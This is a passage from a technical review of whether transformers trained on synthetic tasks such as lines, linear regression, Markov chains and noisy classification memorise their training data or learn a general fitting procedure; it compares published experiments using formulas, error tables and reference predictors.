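where c is the number of training prompts divided by d times their length. With little noise, the gap is simply the fraction of directions absent from training. Ten training functions in 20 dimensions would leave a gap of about 0.5, and twenty would close it. Away from the limit, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/K once K is large. The memorising predictor's gap shrinks far more slowly, since it needs a K exponential in d. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, likewise found that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of training functions.

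Lu and colleagues describe the regime below the threshold as memorisation, but it differs from function lookup. A single matrix Γ cannot compute the exponential weights of the memorising predictor. It retains the space spanned by the training functions, so it should also handle any weighted sum of them, including infinitely many functions that were never on the list. A gap in error is evidence that the model depends on the training functions, but only a direct comparison with the memorising predictor can show that it looks them up.

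The researchers trained small transformers with ordinary attention in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions to test whether the theory extends beyond linear attention. As predicted, the gaps for the three dimensions roughly coincided when plotted against K/d. They approached zero somewhat before K = d. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, the transformer still behaved like the memorising predictor at K = 64, eight times the dimension. Both studies found a threshold roughly proportional to dimension, but Raventós and colleagues found it at about 2,000 functions per dimension rather than about one.

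Part of the discrepancy comes from the definitions, since one is based on a gap closing and the other on a change in the effect of further training. The models also had very different opportunities to memorise. The small transformers trained on a fixed set of 10d² prompts (4,000 in 20 dimensions), while the main model of Raventós and colleagues trained on 128 million fresh prompts.

In all these experiments, the coefficients vary equally in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to training functions with more structure, such as weight vectors that vary a lot in some directions and not at all in others. The threshold is then K = r, where r is the number of directions in which the training distribution varies, whatever the test distribution is. If the training vectors vary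 in only 10 of 20 directions, the threshold is 10, but a model trained on more than 10 functions still makes errors on any test function with a component in the other 10 directions. Adding more training functions from the same distribution cannot remove these errors.

Adding training functions can raise the error of linear attention when the test functions lie mainly in directions that are weak in the training distribution. Letey and colleagues measured this mismatch with a single number, and its rank correlation with the error on new functions was 0.99 in a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention. The new functions in the memorisation test should therefore come from the same distribution as the training functions. Otherwise the gap reflects both lookup and the mismatch in directions. How far apart the training functions lie is separate from how many there are, and *When can in-context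 learning generalize out of task distribution?* defines diversity by something other than their number.

### Models that generalise first and memorise later

The result of the test also depends on when training stops. When Raventós and colleagues trained a small model with K below the threshold, its distance from ridge regression fell to a minimum, then rose as the model approached the memorising predictor. Researchers call this pattern transient generalisation. For lists of up to 1,024 functions, the number of training steps to the minimum grew roughly as K^0.47, so quadrupling the number of functions roughly doubled the number of steps.

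*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a formula for it. The idea is that a transformer's output is a mixture of two predictions:

output = p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction)

In regression, these are the memorising predictor and ridge regression. The share p is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η measures how strongly the training so far favours memorising:

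η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (C_M^β − C_G^β) log 2

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which the memorising predictor beats the generalising one on the training data. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The two predictions have equal weight when η is 0, and the memorising prediction has 95 per cent of the weight when η is 3.

The term with ΔL represents fit. It grows with training, but more slowly than N, assuming that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of data. The complexity term works in the opposite direction, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with several programs and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to include the list of functions, so its complexity grows with K.

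Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the model generalises. Later the fit term catches up and the model shifts towards memorising. With more training functions, the list is longer and the memorising predictor's advantage in fit is smaller, and both delay the switch. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which it should happen:

N* = [(C_M^β − C_G^β) log 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

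The researchers tested the formula on three tasks. In the first, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the proportion of each type. The second is noisy linear regression, mostly in 8 dimensions. The third is a classification task, in which the model finds the label of a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt. The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. The researchers fitted them to the transformer's predictions at some combinations of N and K, and compared the formula with the transformer at others. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions with different model widths, prompt lengths and dimensions. In regression, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformer's predictions on average. In classification, its average agreement with the transformer was 0.92, and for the urns the average rank correlation was 0.97.

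The formula is impressively accurate for one with three parameters, but it predicts behaviour only on prompts from training tasks. The researchers leave new tasks, where lookup causes errors, to future work. The formula also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the model well. For the urns, the last two observed switches to memorising came later than predicted.

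Studies disagree about what further training does when the list of functions is long. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, it only brought the model closer to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the opposite for the urns, where the model drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor even with many tasks. If the formula also holds for regression, models above the threshold may need more training than the experiment gave them before they memorise. The formula allows N* to become practically infinite when the list is so long that the two predictors hardly differ, but this would not explain the regression results, because the predictors still differ clearly at 2¹⁵ functions in 8 dimensions.

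The formula also implies that N* grows faster than linearly with K, while the minimum in the regression experiments moved only as K^0.47. These findings are compatible because the minimum marks when a model starts to move away from ridge regression, while N* marks when it becomes closer to the memorising predictor, which may be much later.

### Partial memorisation in Markov chains

A third possibility is that memorising eventually becomes impossible. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* presents evidence for this from two-layer transformers trained on K Markov chains with 10 states each. The researchers compared each model with four predictors. Two memorise, identifying the training chain from either the frequencies of single states or pairs of neighbouring states. The other two generalise, using the same statistics to predict the next state directly. Of these,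 the one that uses pairs is optimal for new chains.

Early in training, all models predicted from the frequencies of single states. Their later behaviour depended on where K fell relative to two thresholds, K₁ and K₂. Below K₁, the model memorised the chains. Above K₁, it abruptly learned to generalise from pairs of states, after a number of steps that did not depend on K. The researchers attribute K₁ to a race between two circuits, similar to the one Song and Ye describe for division.

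Between K₁ and K₂, the model generalises temporarily before it memorises. The time from the onset of generalisation to the onset of memorisation grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ makes this period about four times as long. The period would become infinite at K₂, so the researchers conjecture that above K₂ the model keeps generalising however long it trains. They can only infer that K₂ exists by extrapolation, because a finite experiment can't distinguish a model that never memorises from one that memorises very late.

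The researchers' chain-by-chain analysis also suggests that, above K₂, the model cannot reliably encode and retrieve any individual chain. If memorisation fails gradually as the list grows, a model may look up some of its training functions and not others. The average error over the list can hide this, so it is worth reporting the error for each function separately.

The researchers also looked for memorisation inside the network. When a model generalises from pairs, its second attention layer concentrates on the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. When it memorises from pairs, that layer's attention stays spread over the whole sequence. The network then builds a summary that identifies the chain, and later parts retrieve the matching transition probabilities. These attention patterns changed together with the predictions, so the resemblance to the reference predictors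 is less likely to be superficial. But the patterns are not conclusive on their own, because the researchers show that the circuit used for memorising can also generalise in some architectures.

### A relative gap that counts prompts and functions together

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) derives the entire course of training for a single layer of linear attention. The model trains throughout on the same P noiseless prompts, each with its own weight vector. Because the output is linear in the trainable parameters, Bai and Huang could write an exact formula for the parameters at every moment and use it to calculate the training and test errors.

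In 10 dimensions, with 100 examples per prompt, they compared P = 10 with P = 100. In both cases the training error quickly settled. With 10 prompts it ended near zero while the test error rose during training, so this model never went through a phase of good generalisation. With 100 prompts the test error fell steadily. As an indicator of memorisation, the researchers propose the relative generalisation gap

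(test error − training error) / training error

and use a value of 5 as a rough boundary. If the training error is 0.01, for example, a test error above 0.06 counts as memorisation.

The boundary is a convention. A model with no regularisation and few prompts can reach a training error of exactly zero, which makes the relative gap infinite whatever the test error is. Bai and Huang therefore also measured how closely the learned matrix resembles the identity matrix, the ideal solution for long prompts. This resemblance increased with P and then levelled off as the relative gap fell.

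A large gap in this model could reflect either verbatim storage or function lookup, because each training function appears in only one prompt, so P is the number of both prompts and functions. Telling them apart would require a test on new prompts from the training functions, which Raventós and colleagues include. The number of prompts probably matters most here. With one small block of parameters set to zero, the model has d² parameters, and P prompts leave d² − P combinations of them undetermined. For P = 10 in 10 dimensions, that is 90 out of 100. Lu and colleagues, who varied prompts and functions separately, found that d functions are enough to cover all directions but that the number of prompts has to grow with d². When each prompt has its own function, increasing P therefore provides enough functions long before it provides enough prompts.

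### Whether the thresholds carry over

| Source | Tasks and model | Measure | Where the change occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Noisy regression in 8 dimensions; transformers with 4 or 8 layers | Effect of more data on the distance to each predictor | 2¹¹ to 2¹² functions (4 layers); 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ (8 layers) |
| Lu and colleagues | Noisy regression; linear attention | Error on new functions minus error on training functions | K = d |
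| Letey and colleagues | The same, with structured coefficients | Error on new functions | K = number of directions in which training functions vary |
| *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Urns, regression and classification; transformers | Relative distance to the two predictors | Moves to larger K as training continues |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* | Markov chains; two-layer transformers | Similarity to four predictors, and attention patterns | K₁ (race between circuits) and K₂ (limit on storage) |
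| Bai and Huang | Regression without noise; linear attention | Relative generalisation gap | Gap of about 5; the matching P varies with dimension and prompt length |

None of these numbers can be carried over from one setting to another. Even within regression, the threshold varies by a factor of thousands depending on the model, the amount of training and how the threshold is defined. The same procedure can still be used on a new model, by training copies on lists of different lengths, saving them at several points in training, and comparing each saved copy with the memorising predictor for its own list.

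Suppose the list of training functions is short enough that the memorising predictor does clearly worse than ridge regression on new functions. If a transformer trained on that list matches ridge regression on new functions, it is not relying on function lookup. It may still show range dependence, because the new functions come from the same distribution as the listed ones.

When the training functions are lines, the test works only if there are very few of them. By the nearest-line calculation, looking up the closest of 100 random lines gives a mean squared error of 0.0085 on new lines, nearly a thousand times that of the transformer that Naim and colleagues trained on a new line in every prompt. If a transformer trained on 100 lines came close to their model's accuracy on new lines, lookup could not explain it, but lookup could explain the same accuracy in a transformer trained on 100,000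 lines.

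## Adding noise to the training data or the prompt

When Naim and colleagues argued that their models had not overfit, one of their reasons was that added noise had not improved the error rates. Researchers use "noise" for at least four different interventions, and each tests something different. The worked prompt 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, from the line 0.5x + 0.2, can illustrate all of them. (A label is the value or class that goes with an input, here 0.3 and 0.5.)

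- Noise on training inputs: the training data pair the label 0.3 with the input 0.25, although the line reaches 0.3 at 0.2.
- Noise on training labels: the training data pair the input 0.2 with a label such as 0.4.
- Noise on prompt labels: training is clean, but every label in the test prompt has a small random error.
- Wrong labels in the prompt: most labels are exact and a few are far off, such as −0.3 instead of 0.3.

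The table compares the result expected from one kind of memorisation alone with the result expected from a model that fits coefficients to the prompt.

| Intervention | Verbatim storage | Function lookup | Range dependence | Fitting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on training inputs | If prompts repeat, fresh noise makes storage harder and may lower the error on new prompts | The model can still store the functions | Limits hardly move | Estimated slopes shrink |
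| Noise on training labels | Stored noise reappears when a training prompt returns | Still the best strategy for a short list | Limits widen with the noise | The model learns to shrink its estimates, like ridge regression |
| Noise on prompt labels | High error, as on any new prompt | Little harm if the stored functions are far apart; like least squares if they are dense | Harm where labels leave the training range | Error falls roughly as 1/n with n examples |
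| Wrong labels in the prompt | High error, as on any new prompt | The stored function's value replaces the wrong label | No particular effect within the range | Reproduces wrong labels in short prompts, averages them out in long ones |

### Noise that fails to help

Adding noise to training inputs is a common way to reduce overfitting. If a network trains repeatedly on the same points, moving each point slightly on every pass makes their exact positions harder to fit and often lowers the error on new data. Naim and colleagues found that noise did not help, and they seem to have concluded from this that there was no overfitting.

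They describe the experiment in one sentence, as adding noise to "our input", and give no noise level, distribution or error figures. They don't specify whether they added the noise to the x values or the labels, or whether they retrained the models. In their conclusion, they add only that the models failed to learn the general form of a line on both noisy and clean data.

The inference would be weak even with these details. Every training batch was new, so there were no repeated examples for the noise to stop the model from memorising. Noise doesn't prevent function lookup either, because a model can still identify one stored function from moderately noisy examples. Raventós and colleagues added noise of variance 0.25 to all their training labels, and their transformers still memorised lists of up to about 64 functions.

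Input noise also makes the task harder, which could hide any benefit. Suppose the model sees x + e instead of x, where e is the noise. Since

ax + b = a(x + e) + b − ae

the input noise acts like label noise of size ae, and this noise is correlated with the input that the model sees. For standard normal inputs and noise of variance 0.1, least squares on a long prompt estimates the slope as a/1.1, about 9 per cent too low. For a slope of 1, this causes a mean squared error of 0.008 on clean queries, although least squares has not memorised anything.

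The experiment would be more informative if it included two control transformers known to memorise, one trained on a short list of functions and the other trained repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts. If the same noise improved neither control, a lack of improvement in the main model would not show whether that model memorises.

### The error that noisy prompts should cause

Noise on the prompt alone allows a sharper test, because the error of a good fitting procedure is known in advance. Take n examples from a line, with independent noise of variance s² on each label. The n labels are a point in n-dimensional space, and the values of all possible lines at the given inputs form a plane in that space. Least squares moves the point to the nearest position on the plane. The noise has variance s² in each of n perpendicular directions, but only two of these lie in the plane. The fitted values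 therefore have a total squared error of 2s² on average, or

2s²/n

per example. With s = 0.5 and n = 40, this is 2 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.0125.

The error on a new input is somewhat larger, since the input may lie outside the spread of the examples. For standard normal inputs, it averages 2s²(n − 1)/(n(n − 3)).

| Examples (s = 0.5) | 2s²/n | Average on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
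| 20 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 0.0132 |

These figures measure error against the true line. Measuring it against noisy labels instead would add s² = 0.25 to every entry and make the differences between models hard to see.

A model whose error follows this curve uses all its examples well. If the error levels off early, the model either does not use the later examples or can only produce a limited set of lines.

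Fitting and lookup produce nearly the same curve when the stored lines are dense. Choosing the best match from 94,000 random lines is almost the same as doing least squares on a fine grid, and the gaps in the grid add only about 0.00001 to the error. A table of 100 lines has an error of 0.0085 even on clean prompts, but the noise largely hides this at s = 0.5. At s = 0.1, the least-squares error with 40 examples drops to 0.0005, and the table's larger error becomes obvious. Lookup is therefore easiest to detect with little or no noise, while noisy prompts are better for finding out how a model combines its examples.

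### Clean training followed by noisy prompts

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on clean prompts in 20 dimensions, then added standard normal noise to the labels of the test prompts. The transformer's error closely followed that of least squares except when the number of examples was near 20. Like least squares, the transformer showed "double descent", in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

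The peak arises because 20 examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so the fit passes through every noisy label. If the inputs are poorly spread, small errors in the labels become large errors in the coefficients. The same can happen with two examples from a line. In the worked prompt, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 turn both labels into 0.4, and the estimated slope drops from 0.5 to 0. Further examples would average out such errors. With fewer examples than coefficients, many coefficient vectors fit exactly, and least squares returns the shortest, which keeps the coefficients small.

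Standard formulas give the expected size of the peak. The normalised error of least squares with n examples is

(1 − n/20) + n/(20(19 − n)) for n below 19, and 1/(n − 21) for n above 21

and its average is infinite in between. The table compares it with ridge regression at the optimal penalty, which here is 1. The ridge figures use an approximation for high dimensions.

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression |
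|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.046 |

An infinite average means that a few prompts produce enormous errors, so in a finite test the peak is high but not infinite.

I think the peak is better evidence than the close match elsewhere. Ridge regression has no peak. There is no reason to expect one from lookup either, because the stored weight vectors have ordinary lengths even when noise makes the model choose the wrong one. The peak suggests that the transformer fits the noise in the prompt much as unregularised least squares does. Garg and colleagues point out that ridge regression would be optimal here, but that a model trained on noiseless data can't be expected to learn it.

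Model size had little effect on the result. Garg and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters in several dimensions, using twice as many examples as dimensions and scaling the noise variance with the dimension. Accuracy was already close to that of least squares at 1.2 million parameters and barely improved beyond that. In 20 dimensions this means an error of around 0.05, while the best of 32 million stored vectors would have an error of 0.216 even without noise.

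The experiment is a poor test of range dependence. The noise raises the labels' standard deviation only from √20 ≈ 4.5 to √21 ≈ 4.6, so few labels fall outside the training range.

### Training on noisy labels

When the training labels contain noise, the transformer is compared with ridge regression instead of least squares. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that compute ridge regression to any desired precision. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

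*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that the predictions of trained models closely matched those of gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Very wide and deep models approached the Bayesian optimum. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that the late layers encode the weight vector and the moment matrices, which are the sums of products used to calculate the least-squares solution. This makes it more likely that the models carry out a regression internally.

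A model that matches ridge regression must still have learned something specific about its training data, because the right ridge penalty does not appear in the prompt. If the penalty is the same throughout training, the model can store it in its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that in-context learning in general is algorithmic but shaped by the training distribution.

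Clean prompts can reveal a stored penalty. In the earlier example with two stored functions, where the penalty was 0.25, ridge regression multiplies the correct estimate by n/(n + 0.25). For w = 1, its squared error at x = 1 is therefore

(0.25/(n + 0.25))²

or 0.0006 with 10 examples and 0.00004 with 40. This error falls roughly as 1/n², while the error due to noise falls only as 1/n. If a model trained on noisy labels shows the faster decline on clean prompts, it is probably applying a penalty from training.

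Training on a mixture of noise levels is more demanding, because the right penalty varies from prompt to prompt. Ten widely scattered examples need more shrinkage than ten that lie exactly on a line, which need almost none. The best predictor averages the ridge predictions for all possible noise levels, weighting each level by its probability given the prompt. A useful baseline is ridge regression with the true noise level of each prompt, which the experimenter knows but the model has to estimate. A model that comes close to this baseline at every noise level must be adjusting its penalty to the examples.

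### Noise and coefficients that are not normally distributed

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained the standard 12-layer model on regression problems with many other distributions. They compared it with least squares, ridge regression and regression on absolute residuals, which is less sensitive to outliers because it does not square the residuals.

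| What varied | Distribution | Transformer's error compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Exponential (all positive) | Lower up to about 30 examples |
| Coefficients | Laplace (symmetric, with more extreme values) | Lower up to about 25 examples |
| Coefficients | Random direction, fixed length | Similar |
| Inputs | Gamma (all positive), or correlated from one example to the next | Similar |
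| Noise | Bernoulli (0 or 1) | Slightly lower |
| Noise | Exponential | Lower once there are slightly more examples than dimensions |
| Noise | Gamma | Clearly lower throughout |
| Noise | Poisson (whole numbers from 0) | Slightly lower from about 10 examples |
| Noise | Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom (infinite variance) | Clearly lower |
| Noise | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (finite variance) | Similar |

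Cao and colleagues take the model's advantage on exponential coefficients as evidence that it infers their distribution from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that it learned the distribution in training. The paper states that the models in the input experiments were trained and tested on the same distribution. If this also holds for the coefficient experiments, every training function had positive coefficients with a mean of 1. Before the first example, a model that set all coefficients to 1 would then have half the error of one that predicted zero, as the baselines do. This knowledge helps on the training distribution but would hurt if the test coefficients were negative, so it is more like range dependence than a flexible procedure.

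The results on noise have a different problem. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have a positive mean, so they shift the labels upwards. The paper does not mention subtracting this mean. A transformer can learn to add the average shift, but the baselines fit functions of the form w·x, which have no intercept to absorb it. The square of the mean, divided by the variance, measures how much the shift matters. This ratio equals the shape parameter for gamma noise and the rate for Poisson noise, and the transformer's advantage grew with both parameters. For exponential noise the ratio is 1 at every rate, and the transformer's advantage did not grow as the rate changed. One would expect this pattern if much of the advantage came from the missing intercept.

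One baseline is also weaker than the paper suggests. Cao and colleagues treat regression on absolute residuals as the maximum-likelihood method for exponential noise, the one that makes the observed labels most probable. But exponential noise is never negative, so the fitted function must not exceed any label, and their derivation omits this condition. For a constant function, maximum likelihood gives the smallest label, while regression on absolute residuals gives the median.

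Student-t noise has a mean of zero, so a missing intercept can't explain the transformer's advantage over the baselines at 2 degrees of freedom. The transformer seems to resist outliers better in this case. The comparison with 3 degrees of freedom is less reliable than it looks, because those models trained for 200,000 steps instead of 500,000. The caption to the main noise results gives the training loss as absolute error, but the conclusion stresses that the models learned this robustness from squared error.

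### Reproducing wrong labels from the prompt

Ordinary noise changes every label a little. If only some labels are wrong, an experimenter can also query the model on a mislabelled input and see whether it returns the wrong label. Frei and Vardi (2024) analysed this for classification with linear attention in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*. Each task has two clusters of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, and the label y is +1 or −1 depending on the cluster. The training labels are clean, but at test time each label in the prompt is flipped with probability p.

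Frei and Vardi call it benign overfitting in context when a model returns every label in the prompt, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs nearly as well as the label noise allows. They illustrate this with a list of countries and capitals that contains some errors. The model repeats the errors for the listed countries but gives the right capitals for others.

For a prompt with M examples, the model's prediction for an input x is the sign of

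((1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀWx

where W is a learned matrix. Training makes W behave much like a multiple of the identity matrix. If W is exactly the identity, the model returns the label of example k whenever

‖xₖ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₖ (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ) > 0

The first term is the example's contribution towards predicting its own label, and it grows with the dimension. The sum contains the contributions of the other examples, which tend to push the prediction away from a wrong label.

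Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 20 examples, four of them with wrong labels, and let R be the length of μ. At the input of a wrongly labelled example, its own vote is about 1,000 + R². The other examples contribute −13R² on average, since 16 of them are right and three are wrong. The total is 1,000 − 12R². For a new input there is no such vote, and the score for the correct class averages 12R². Taking random variation into account gives approximately:

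| R | Wrong labels returned | New inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly all | 63% |
| 6 | nearly all | 99.6% |
| 10 | 14% | nearly all |

Only R = 6 produces benign overfitting. At R = 2 the clusters overlap too much to classify well, and at R = 10 the correctly labelled examples outweigh the mislabelled ones. Frei and Vardi found the same three regimes in their experiments. They also proved that benign overfitting occurs when the dimension d is high and R grows faster than d^(1/4) but more slowly than d^(1/2), provided the prompt has enough examples and there are as many training tasks as dimensions.

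In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) used the same one-matrix model but also flipped some labels in the training tasks. In one experiment they flipped 20 per cent of both prompt and query labels, in 1,500 dimensions with R = 8.97. The model reproduced 99 per cent of the prompt labels and was 80 per cent accurate on new inputs, the maximum when a fifth of the query labels are wrong. The calculation with the identity matrix predicts the same two figures. With R = 1.35, accuracy on new inputs was no better than chance. With R = 8.97 and 30 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy on new inputs was 63 per cent, against a maximum of 70.

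When only the prompt labels contained errors, Chandrupatla and colleagues found benign overfitting in nearly every setting. For example, with 20 per cent of labels flipped in 500 dimensions, they report perfect scores on both prompt examples and new inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, which predicts that the model would return only about half of the wrong labels and so score roughly 90 per cent on the prompt examples. The perfect score would make sense if it measured agreement with the true labels, but then the model would be correcting errors, not memorising them. Separate scores for correctly and wrongly labelled examples would show which it was doing.

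When benign overfitting does occur, the model has memorised the prompt, not its training data. The flipped labels in a new test prompt did not exist during training, so the weights cannot contain them, and the model cannot access them without the prompt. If the model returns a flipped label, that is evidence against function lookup, because a stored function would give its own value at that input. Correcting the label is not evidence for lookup, however, since a procedure that fits a function to the prompt can also correct it using the other examples.

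Regression allows a similar test. When there are no more examples than coefficients, least squares fits every label exactly, even the wrong ones. Garg and colleagues ran a version without noise in 20 dimensions, with a query that repeated an input from the prompt. With ten examples, the transformer's normalised error was 0.001, although even least squares has an average error of 0.5 on a new input. By the rate–distortion bound, if the model had chosen the best of 32 million stored vectors, its error on the repeated inputs would have been at least 0.02. Changing the label of the repeated example would make the test more sensitive, since least squares would return the altered label exactly and lookup generally would not.

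## Sweeping the training and test distributions

In a distribution sweep, experimenters keep a trained model fixed and test it on coefficients, inputs or both drawn from wider and wider ranges. The noise tests keep the functions and inputs close to those used in training. Least squares makes no error on clean data at any width, so any error in the sweep comes from the model. Naim and colleagues base most of their case against ICL₂ on this test.

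### The procedure for lines

1. Train a model with a, b and x all drawn from one distribution, such as U(−1, 1), the uniform distribution between −1 and 1.
2. Choose a test width σ and draw 100 test lines with a and b from U(−σ, σ). Keep the inputs at U(−1, 1).
3. Fix the random seed, so that every model sees the same lines and the same inputs.
4. Score the model from the third prediction onwards, and compare its MSE with those of least squares and the zero predictor.
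5. Repeat with larger σ. Then widen the inputs instead of the coefficients, and finally widen both.

Using the same test lines for every model removes much of the chance variation. At σ = 10, the average squared value of 100 random lines varies by about 7 per cent from one draw to the next, so two equally good models tested on different draws could seem to differ by that much.

With inputs from U(−1, 1), the average squared value of a test line, by which normalised MSE divides, is

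(σ²/3) × (1/3 + 1) = 4σ²/9

or 0.44 at σ = 1 and 44 at σ = 10. If a method's predictions grow in proportion to the labels, its MSE grows as σ² and its normalised MSE stays constant. A rise in normalised MSE is therefore the sign of range dependence.

### Model size and training distribution

In their study of lines, Naim and colleagues first trained on coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution. They then drew test coefficients from normal distributions with standard deviation σ and left the inputs unchanged. These are the MSEs for some of their 30-odd models:

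| Layers and heads | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 119.4 |
| 6 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 87.9 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Zero predictor | 2.2 | 7.1 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

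Larger models do better here, but even the largest has about a third of the zero predictor's error at σ = 10.

The researchers also trained models on a two-peaked distribution (an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on −1 and 1) and on U(−5, 5). For this comparison, they drew the test inputs from U(−1, 1).

| Training distribution | Layers | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
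| Normal | 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1.58 | 50.35 |
| Normal | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.32 | 3.14 | 73.93 |
| Two-peaked | 6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 18.01 |
| Two-peaked | 12 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 30.23 |
| U(−5, 5) | 6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 15.07 |
| U(−5, 5) | 12 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.92 | 64.39 |

At σ = 10 the smaller model has the lower error for all three training distributions, so larger models don't always do better outside the range. Sorting the inputs in increasing order also changed the results. For the 12-layer model with normal training, it lowered the error at σ = 10 from 73.93 to 58.56. Least squares doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

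Naim and colleagues take the similar results at σ = 1 and σ = 2 as evidence that the models had not memorised their training data. This evidence seems weak because all three training distributions cover most of the lines tested at these widths, so a model that stored a dense enough sample of training lines would also do well whichever distribution it was trained on. By the nearest-line calculation, a table of about 2,100 random lines from U(−5, 5) has an error of only 0.01 on lines in that range. At σ = 5, the errors of the 12-layer models differ by a factor of four, as expected under range dependence.

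### What the error outside the range can reveal

Naim and Asher (2025), in *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, extended the sweep from lines to polynomials. The current version, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, formalised ICL₁ and ICL₂. Its standard model has 12 layers and is trained on U(−1, 1).

Its MSE of 0.000009 on lines from that range is about as low as transformers get on this kind of problem. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the MSE stops improving near 0.00001, even when the examples determine the answer, while simple gradient descent is nine orders of magnitude more precise.

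The table sets the model's error at larger widths beside two reference curves, which follow from the set-up by calculation.

| σ | Transformer, MSE | Transformer, normalised MSE | Perfect fit, output limited to ±2 | Best single training line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 3.47 | 5.69 |
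| 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 25.96 | 32.40 |

The first reference is an imaginary model that fits every line perfectly but cannot output a value beyond ±2, the largest value possible in training. At σ = 2, a test value can exceed this limit by at most |ax|. The squared excess, averaged over b, is |ax|³/12. Since |ax|³ averages 0.5, the model's MSE is 0.5/12 ≈ 0.04.

The second is a function lookup with unlimited memory, which has stored every line in the training range and always picks the best one. If a test line has a slope of 1.7, the best stored slope is 1. The squared shortfall in each coefficient averages (σ − 1)³/(3σ), so the MSE is

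(1/3 + 1) × (σ − 1)³/(3σ) = 4(σ − 1)³/(9σ)

The transformer's error is below this at every width above 1, and at σ = 2 it is about five times lower. Averaging stored lines, as the memorising predictor does, would not help, because an average of slopes between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1. The transformer's lower error is therefore evidence against function lookup for lines, which the comparison of sizes could not provide. It does not rule out the conjecture that the model stores sequences and adjusts them, since the adjustment might take its predictions beyond the stored lines.

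The perfect fit with limited output comes much closer to the transformer's curve, although it has memorised nothing except two limits. This is why failure outside the training range is evidence of range dependence but not of stored examples. Most of the error at large σ comes from values that never occurred in training, and it says little about how the model arrives at its accurate predictions inside the range. (The resemblance doesn't prove that the transformer works like the imaginary model either. Why its predictions level off is a separate question.)

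### Comparison with kernel methods

Least squares has an unfair advantage in these tests, because it assumes from the start that the function is a line. Naim, Bolte and Asher therefore also used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the labels of similar inputs. Its prediction is

ŷ = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where y contains the labels in the prompt, K the similarities between the example inputs, and k(x) their similarities to the query. The researchers tried two measures of similarity: a radial one, which decays with distance, and a polynomial one. They set λ to 0.001 and fixed all settings in advance, without tuning them on the wider test distributions.

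The labels enter this formula only through y, so multiplying them all by ten multiplies the prediction by ten. Naim, Bolte and Asher tested this property directly. They took prompts from the training distribution, multiplied every label by a factor α, and measured

r(α) = (average size of the new prediction) / (α × average size of the old prediction)

For least squares and kernel ridge regression, r(α) stays close to 1. For the transformer it falls well below 1 as α grows.

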